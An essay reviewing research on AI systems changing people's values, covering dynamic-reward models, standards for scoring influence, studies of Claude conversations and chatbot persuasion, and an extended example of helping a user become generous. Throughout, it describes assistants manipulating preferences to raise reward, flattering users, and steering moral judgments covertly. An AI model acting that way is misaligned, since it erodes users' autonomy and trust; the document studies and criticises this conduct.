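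Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Eventually she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If soothing her worries produced more satisfaction during training than encouraging her to keep up good habits, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction will soothe her. She ends up content and endorses the assistant's influence, although it would have horrified her at the start.

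### A model in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe this sort of problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, the probability of each next state after each action, and a single, unchanging reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

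Carroll and colleagues introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a whole family of reward functions. A variable, θ, stands for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each value of θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the world, so the same step may get one score from the person as she is and another from the person she could become. (The definition lists θ separately from the state of the world. Designers could fold it into the state, but they would still have to decide which θ should score each step.)

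A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. For example, Bob at first rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards.

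Most of us feel that Bob's later values shouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may be unable to show this, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, the same numbers could describe a system that makes Irene generous or one that makes her cruel.

### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which values should score the system's behaviour.

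| Standard | Values that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current ("real-time") | The person's values at that step | Changing her pays if her new values are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Her values at the end | Her earlier objections carry no weight |
| Initial | Her values at the start | It can entrench them, or leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The values she would have had at that step without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and changing her may still pay |
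| Constrained current | Her values at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | It may leave the system with little to do |
| Myopic | Her current values, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged | One set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

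Some of these standards resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that counts clicks roughly follows the current standard. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers they have just read, then train the system to produce the kind those people preferred. This is closer to the final standard, so an answer can do well by flattering the reader before she rates it.

The initial standard looks safest because it gives a system no credit for satisfying values that the system itself instilled, but it has two drawbacks. First, a therapy chatbot that learned a man's values while he still approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Second, the standard can give a system reason to change someone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living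 as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition talks him into that life and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that the current standard can favor changing a person's values. Suppose she can have only two sets of values, each action has only one possible outcome, and she can't go back once she has changed. If the system could satisfy the changed person more, on average, than it could ever satisfy the unchanged one, then over a long enough period the best policy by that standard always changes her.

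Making the system short-sighted does not reliably prevent this. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one for which any change that is better under some of those values is worse under others. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

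### A worked example

Hannah wants to learn the cello, and she has an AI assistant for ten weeks. If it helps her practise, the result scores 8 by the values she starts with. It could instead begin by making her love quiz videos, which it can supply endlessly. That result scores 2 by her initial values and 9 by her new ones.

On the initial standard, the assistant should help her practise, because her initial values give that option 8 and conversion 2. On the final standard, it should convert her, because her final values would then give 9, compared with 8 if it left her values alone.

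Under the current standard, whether the assistant should convert her depends on how long the conversion takes. Suppose the points build up evenly, so that a week of practice is worth 0.8, and a week of videos is worth 0.2 by her old values and 0.9 by her new ones. Ten weeks of practice then total 8. If the conversion takes one week, the total is 0.2 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.3, so the assistant should convert her. If it takes two weeks, the total is 0.4 + (8 × 0.9) = 7.6, so it should help her practise. But a long enough contract would reverse the second result. The two weeks of conversion lose 1.2 points compared with practice, and each later week gains 0.1, so conversion scores higher over any period longer than 14 weeks.

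An assistant that looks one week ahead should help Hannah practise the cello. An assistant that follows the natural-shifts or constrained standard should also help, provided she would have gone on loving the cello without the assistant. Under the privileged standard, the answer depends on the values the designers choose.

To apply ParetoUD, suppose that both the cello-loving and the quiz-loving Hannah would give 3 to having no assistant. Conversion fails, because the cello-loving Hannah gives it only 2. If the quiz-loving Hannah would give 4 to ten weeks of cello practice, practice passes. If she would give it 1, practice fails too, and the assistant should do nothing. This seems wrong, because the low score that denies Hannah help with the cello comes from someone who will never exist unless the assistant creates her.

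The example also assumes that the scores of Hannah's two selves are comparable, but her preferences don't determine the units. Halving all the quiz-loving Hannah's scores wouldn't change which things she prefers to which, but conversion would then score 4.5 and lose on the final standard. Adding Bob's −100 to his later 100s involves the same assumption. The initial standard avoids this assumption because the 8 and the 2 come from the same values, and ParetoUD avoids it by comparing scores only within each set of values.

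Designers could look for a common unit, such as how many hours of sleep Hannah would give up for each result. But the conversion might change how she feels about sleep. If designers simply treat the numbers as comparable, a system could score well by getting her to rate everything a 9.

Under the initial standard, which serves the preferences Irene had when the system first learned them, much depends on when she got her assistant. If she got it the week after the conditioning ended, it would serve her devotion to the poor and might entrench it. If she had already owned it for years, it would go on booking expensive restaurants. None of the eight standards directly takes into account how her values changed. The old Irene's reward function could give a low score to being conditioned and a higher one to being persuaded, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such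 preferences only indirectly, in this way. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is a mistake to make preferences the basic target of alignment. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and they can use expected utility theory to work out how to satisfy those preferences but not to decide which ones are worth having. Learning a reward function can work for a limited task such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price. It is much less suitable for an assistant that helps with someone's whole life for years.

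One suggestion is that an assistant should serve the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. This helps when her preferences change because she has learned something. But her values can also drift, or she can deliberately take up a new way of life, and then her later preferences need not be better informed than her earlier ones. Adding up the preferences of her past, present and future selves would require a weight for each self, and it would ignore that they are all one person with one life to lead.

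Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each system to standards that suit its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. If Irene used one to manage her money, it would presumably pay the donations she ordered and mention that she had no pension, but it would not try to condition her into giving more or less. The main attraction of this proposal is that the assistant could do all this without knowing whether her devotion was authentic.

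Somebody still has to set the standards, though. People who admire generosity might agree that a good assistant should encourage it, then fail to object when the encouragement became manipulative. Agreement would also be worth little if the charity had conditioned some of the negotiators.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports a related warning by Edelman and colleagues. They call a value "thin" if it comes with little or no justification, and they fear that systems aligned with thin values will adopt norms that result from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. They propose recording "thick" values, which include a justification. This would probably exclude the cruel Irene's ideal. But the generous Irene can explain why poor people need the money, so her ideal would count as thick despite its origin.

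Other researchers want systems to follow individual preferences more closely. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to training on averages because the average user may resemble nobody. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on the average gives everyone direct answers. She grants that personalisation could entrench people's values or make manipulation easier, but thinks universal safety limits can keep these risks manageable. A personalised system would try to separate Irene's stable preferences from her passing moods. Her devotion is as stable as anything about her, so the system would learn it as one of her preferences.

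### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the dynamic-reward model but doubt that ParetoUD would be much use, since it would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede this themselves. Kanwal and Tran also think that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should regulate it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

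- Inner coherence limits how much conflict builds up between the layers of her preferences.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is at the end, looking back on what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
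- Empowerment means that the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose an AI system had conditioned Irene on the charity's behalf. Requiring reflective endorsement would not have ruled this out, because Irene is delighted when she looks back at the end. Requiring epistemic integrity would not have ruled it out either, because the conditioning involved no false claims. Her wants and values may have clashed for the first few weeks, but they now fit together very well. Empowerment would count against the conditioning if it left her unable to give up the ideal.

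Most of the protection must therefore come from bounded influence, which measures the distance between Irene's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, and caps both the distance at each moment and the total over time. If the baseline is minimal intervention, tight caps would have protected her from conditioning, but they would also have ruled out the persuasion variant, in which open argument changes her just as much. The caps might allow both conditioning and persuasion if the baseline is a human tutor, since a good tutor could perhaps have brought her to the same ideal. A limit on distance doesn't separate persuasion from conditioning, which is the distinction most important to historical accounts of autonomy.

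The same constraint would require an assistant that arrived after the conditioning to leave her generosity roughly as it found it, and to do the same with the cruel Irene's ideal. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing preferences involve structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and they think a system may need to intervene in those cases. It could then try to change the cruel ideal and leave the generous one alone, but only because someone had already judged which of the two needed changing. They present the framework as a sketch, leave open how to measure distance and how large the limits should be, and don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones.

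### Values with a discrediting origin

If an AI system should take account of where values come from, it may have to question many more values than Irene's. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct. They adapt an example from Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Some of these arguments apply to nearly all moral values, and others to particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species.

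Dale and Saad regard these debunking arguments as extremely controversial. But they think the arguments matter for alignment even if unsound, since they may reasonably make us less confident in some values. The arguments might also affect whose preferences an AI system should count. If hostility to outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, and a debunking argument discredited that hostility, designers might leave those preferences out.

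However, Dale and Saad do not want AI systems to drop values too readily. A system that learned to discount tribal feelings might go on to discount the importance of friends and family. It might also notice that humans had shaped its own values, often by methods unrelated to truth, and reject those too. Dale and Saad would rather systems changed their values too little than too much, and they want people to be able to correct them. Their reason is that a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a good response would not fix a system that was already dangerous. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test the parliament, researchers might give it fabricated evidence that evolution explains why we think early death is bad, and see whether it would vote to kill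 an imaginary person for a slightly larger budget.

Irene's conditioning is a lot like the pill. If she found out about it, she could no longer treat the strength of her conviction as evidence that relieving poverty matters. An AI system that uses people's moral convictions to work out what is valuable should therefore give hers little weight and look instead at the reasons for relieving poverty.

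The assistant that pays her bills, by contrast, has to identify what she wants done with her money, and a debunking argument does not show that the wish isn't hers. Evolution probably explains much of why parents love their own children more than other people's, yet we still consider that love their own. Dale and Saad think the right target may vary with a system's power. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its user, it may be fine to align it with that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

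Dale and Saad's caution also suggests that if Irene's assistant came across the charity's files, it should ask her about the donations rather than cancel them because their origin looked bad. They recommend training systems to ask a human overseer before taking any high-stakes action, and Irene is the natural person to ask about her own money.

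## How an AI system can help people revise their values

An assistant that asks Irene whether she still wants to make her donations may affect her answer by how it words the question. Someone who asks an assistant to help her change is even more open to its influence. What counts as legitimate help depends partly on how much these systems influence people and how people react to that influence.

### Conversations with Claude

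*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

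They also looked for "value judgment distortion potential". A conversation has this when the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, so that its values could replace the user's own. In typical severe cases, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, and the users rarely pushed back. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential, one in 210 moderate and one in 70 mild, or roughly 2% altogether.

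The word "potential" is important because the researchers couldn't see what users valued or what they did afterwards. They found no conversation in this sample where a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted. But their method could detect this only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really shifted would be unlikely to do so. The rates are also rough. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only in the severe cases.

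Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually made distorted value judgments or acted against their values. This lower share is not very surprising, because those signs often included expressions of regret.

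In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict among 2,939 people who wrote about their political opinions with and without AI. The writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the changes. So a thumbs-up is poor evidence that someone would endorse a response on reflection, and a system that learns from such ratings may learn to take over people's judgments.

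### What the study means by authentic values

Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values. They define values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, an idea they take from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In their example, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important, but an assistant pressures her, without her realizing it, into thinking economic needs should come first.

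This definition is closest to a structural account of authenticity, because it compares a person's judgment with values she already has. Frankfurt would ask whether she accepts the judgment, while Sharma and colleagues ask whether it agrees with her deeper values. The unconscious pressure in the example adds a historical element, but that pressure affects only the judgment. The definition leaves open how she got the deeper values. Irene's devotion to the poor therefore seems to count as an authentic value despite the conditioning, and an assistant that talked her into keeping more money for herself might be distorting her judgment.

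Sharma and colleagues also think that each person has to discover her values for herself, an idea they connect with Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy. They warn that even a well-intentioned assistant may disempower people by substituting its own values for theirs. The idea of discovery suits someone who realises that she cared about the forest all along, but it is less suitable for someone who doesn't yet care and would like to. If the selfish Irene had asked an assistant to help her become generous, her deepest values would have been the ones she wanted to leave behind.

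### Changing beliefs and changing values

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on whether a chatbot could push moral judgments in a chosen direction. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5.

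Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the push towards leniency lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and the average was 6.81 at the follow-up. The comparison of both directions could include only 26 people, whose average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the push towards strictness and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

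Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of this might be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. The neutral scenarios are a weak check on this because they started close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can like someone they know is trying to influence them.

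Although the article's title refers to values, the participants rated particular acts. Someone who becomes more lenient about the manager may value fairness as much as before but now believe that the relative badly needed the job. Most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes or behaviour rather than values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted political attitudes 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. But someone who donates after such a conversation may already have cared about children.

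A change of belief is usually easier to check than a change of values. If an assistant tells someone that a charity spends most of its income on salaries, she can look up the accounts. If it makes her care less about strangers, she has no similar record to check, and she may no longer see anything wrong with caring less.

### Wanting to have different values

Wanting values one doesn't have can seem irrational. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who takes a music appreciation class because she would like to love classical music. She wouldn't need the class if she already loved it, but since she doesn't, it is hard to see why she should spend her evenings on symphonies that bore her. She might want a good grade, but then the grade would satisfy her even if the music never meant anything to her.

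Callard answers that the student acts on what she calls a proleptic reason. The student knows she only partly grasps what is good about music, and she regards her present motives as stand-ins for a better one she hopes to acquire by listening. Callard calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from ambition, which aims at something whose value the person thinks she already understands, such as wealth.

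If Callard is right, the selfish Irene could reasonably have asked for help to become generous, even though she couldn't yet say what was good about generosity. Her request would also have been a reason not to serve only her existing values, since she made it because she thought they were missing something. But aspiration is something a person does. A music teacher can choose the recordings and point out what to listen for, but the student has to learn to hear it. If the student paid a hypnotist to make her love music overnight, the love might be her own on Mele's account, because she arranged the bypassing herself, but she still wouldn't have learned what the class was supposed to teach her.

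Aspirants are also easy to exploit, because they act partly on trust. The leaders of Ruth's religious community could tell a new member that she will understand their teaching once she has lived by it. A music teacher tells a bored student much the same thing. The student is safer because she can ask other musicians whether the teacher is any good, notice after a year that nothing has changed, and drop the class.

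### Tests for a helper

According to Frankfurt, a user's new values are her own if she accepts them on reflection, so an AI assistant should find out whether she does. But an assistant that is good at changing people's values may be equally good at getting them to accept the change. It should therefore ask her before it starts whether she would accept the change, and ask again afterwards. It should keep her first answer in her own words so that she can compare the two answers.

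Dworkin's condition of procedural independence and Mele's worry about bypassing both support telling the user which methods the assistant is using and why. Users can't assess an influence they don't know about. Disclosure also makes some methods ineffective. Flattery often stops working when the flatterer explains it, though an argument still works when the listener knows it is an argument. But conditioning can still work after disclosure, so a disclosed method is legitimate only if it also leaves the user able to reject the result.

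Christman's 1991 test is whether a person would have resisted the process that formed her value if she had attended to it. An assistant that works openly can describe what it plans for the next month and ask whether she objects. It should ask again later, because someone who agreed to a plan in January may not like what it has become by June. A readable record of its suggestions would also help her apply Christman's later test, which requires an adequate description of how she acquired the value.

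On relational accounts, she must also be free to question the assistant and to stop using it. Oshana would look at how much power it has over her, which is greater if it also manages her money and her calendar. Westlund's test is whether she can answer critics, so it helps if she discusses the change with people who might disagree with it. Leaving should be easy, so she should be able to take her notes with her, and the assistant should not plead with her to stay.

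Someone who wanted to become cruel could pass all these tests. An assistant has good reason to refuse to help him because of the harm he would do to other people, not because of any defect in his autonomy. Sharma and colleagues similarly excluded conversations with malicious users from their analysis because they think a model should not empower people to pursue harmful aims.

### Gwen asks for help

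Gwen earns a good salary and hates spending it on other people. When a friend pays for dinner for the third time in a row, she writes to her AI assistant that she is ashamed of being so stingy and wants to become a generous person.

The assistant asks what Gwen has in mind before suggesting anything. The order matters because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) found, people using an opinionated writing assistant shift from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. Gwen describes an aunt who noticed what people needed and never seemed to keep count. The assistant points out that she has mentioned two aims, to stop feeling ashamed and to become more like her aunt, and that paying for the next dinner might achieve the first. She says she wants the second, though she can't quite explain what is so good about it, which makes her an aspirant in Callard's sense.

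The assistant suggests a month's trial in which Gwen would give £30 to a local food bank, help there one Saturday, and do something useful for a friend every week. It explains that noticing what people need may lead her to care more about them, that this may not work, and that she can stop whenever she likes. Gwen agrees. So far the assistant has passed all the tests.

Two weeks later, she reports that the Saturday was dull and that she resents the £30. A good helper would treat this as information, and might ask what was dull about the day or suggest cooking for a neighbour instead. It could also tell her what the food bank bought with the money and who needed it. This appeal may well move her, but it is accurate and concerns the reasons for giving.

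Help turns into manipulation if the assistant replies that Gwen's aunt would be disappointed in her. The assistant doesn't know whether this is true, and it is using the shame she confessed to as a way to keep her from considering stopping. Gwen chose the aim, but she didn't agree to this way of pursuing it. She might give another £30 to get rid of the shame and learn nothing about generosity.

A less obvious method would be to answer warmly when Gwen mentions giving and a little coldly when she mentions buying something for herself. Every message could be true and look harmless on its own. But the pattern is a mild version of what the charity did to Irene, because it makes Gwen uneasy about her pleasures without giving her any reason to assess. It would be less objectionable if she had asked for it, as people sometimes ask a friend to be strict with them, and could switch it off.

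The assistant could also fail by telling Gwen that she is obviously a generous person already. She would enjoy hearing it and might stop trying to change. This may be the most likely failure in practice, given how users rated the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

After three months, Gwen gives £100 a month and likes having people to dinner. Then she says she will give away her £15,000 savings. This is more generous, but it may not be what she aspired to. The assistant could mention that she had been saving for a year off work and ask what her friends think. If it cheered her on just because she was moving in the direction she had asked for, it would be treating her first request as an order she could never revise.

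### Company rules and European law

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from Claude. The constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, and accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. These rules resemble the tests of disclosure and endorsement. They would forbid the remark about Gwen's aunt even though Gwen had chosen the aim.

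OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. This clearly covers an assistant that steers Gwen toward generosity for its own or its developer's purposes. It is less clear how the rule applies when the agenda is Gwen's, though the Model Spec's honesty requirements would still rule out false claims about her aunt.

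Both documents state what a company wants from its own models, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that Claude's behaviour sometimes falls short of such aims. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, is law and has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

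Article 5's requirement of harm matters when manipulation produces an admirable ideal. If an app secretly conditioned its users to give £5 a month to charity and enjoy it, the app might escape Article 5 because nobody suffered significant harm, though other laws might still forbid it. The rule against manipulation in Anthropic's constitution doesn't require harm. It seems reasonable for a ban with heavy fines to be narrower than a standard of good conduct, but a practice that Article 5 permits may still fail to respect people's autonomy.

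### Whether an assistant can be neutral

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, told the assistant to inform people without trying to influence them. Critics of this ideal say it is impossible, because an assistant has to mention some considerations before others and leave many out.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) provide some evidence for the critics. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. Three groups first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to act as a thinking partner and never recommend a decision or advocate any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values.

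Compared with the readers, people who talked to an assistant shifted towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points. The change came mainly from values such as achievement and power, and participants did not report a comparable drop in concern for others. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Participants' opinions of the assistants did not predict who shifted. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the effect.

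An assistant that tried to be neutral might therefore work slightly against Gwen's aim without anyone intending it. That doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. A surgeon describing an operation has to choose what to mention first, but she doesn't have to hide the risk of death. The more serious difficulty is that an assistant can't disclose a tendency that nobody has measured. Developers could run experiments like this one and publish the results, and Sharma and colleagues recommend standard assessments so that people can compare assistants' values before choosing one. If Gwen knew that such conversations could briefly change her priorities, she could wait a day before making a large decision.

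### People whom someone has already manipulated

The opposite objection is that an assistant that refuses to influence people's values leaves them with whatever values earlier manipulators gave them. Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she has begun to doubt her faith, feels sick with guilt about it, and wants help getting rid of the doubts. If the assistant merely helps her act on her present values, it will finish the manipulation that the leaders of her community started.

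This is a good objection to passivity, but it doesn't justify changing Ruth's values in secret. The assistant can help her calm down without helping her suppress her doubts. It can ask whether she would like to think one of them through. It can also tell her that many believers have had similar doubts, and that some kept their faith while others left. If she says no, it can drop the subject and leave the offer open. An assistant that deliberately weakened her faith without telling her would bypass her capacities again, even if it was right about her community.

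The assistant might also be wrong about Ruth's community, because it hears only her side and can't observe the leaders or talk to her friends. Claude has confidently told some users that their partners were manipulating them, which shows how trying to rescue people can become another way of taking over their judgment. Some of those partners may have been abusive, and an assistant that said nothing about signs of abuse would fail the people who most needed help. It can describe the signs, explain why they are worrying, and give the user a helpline number without passing judgment on someone it has never met.

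An assistant can offer most of this help to everyone, so it doesn't have to decide first who has been manipulated. Ruth, Gwen and the conditioned Irene could all benefit from someone who asks where an ideal came from, gives them the best case against it, and accepts their decision if they keep it.
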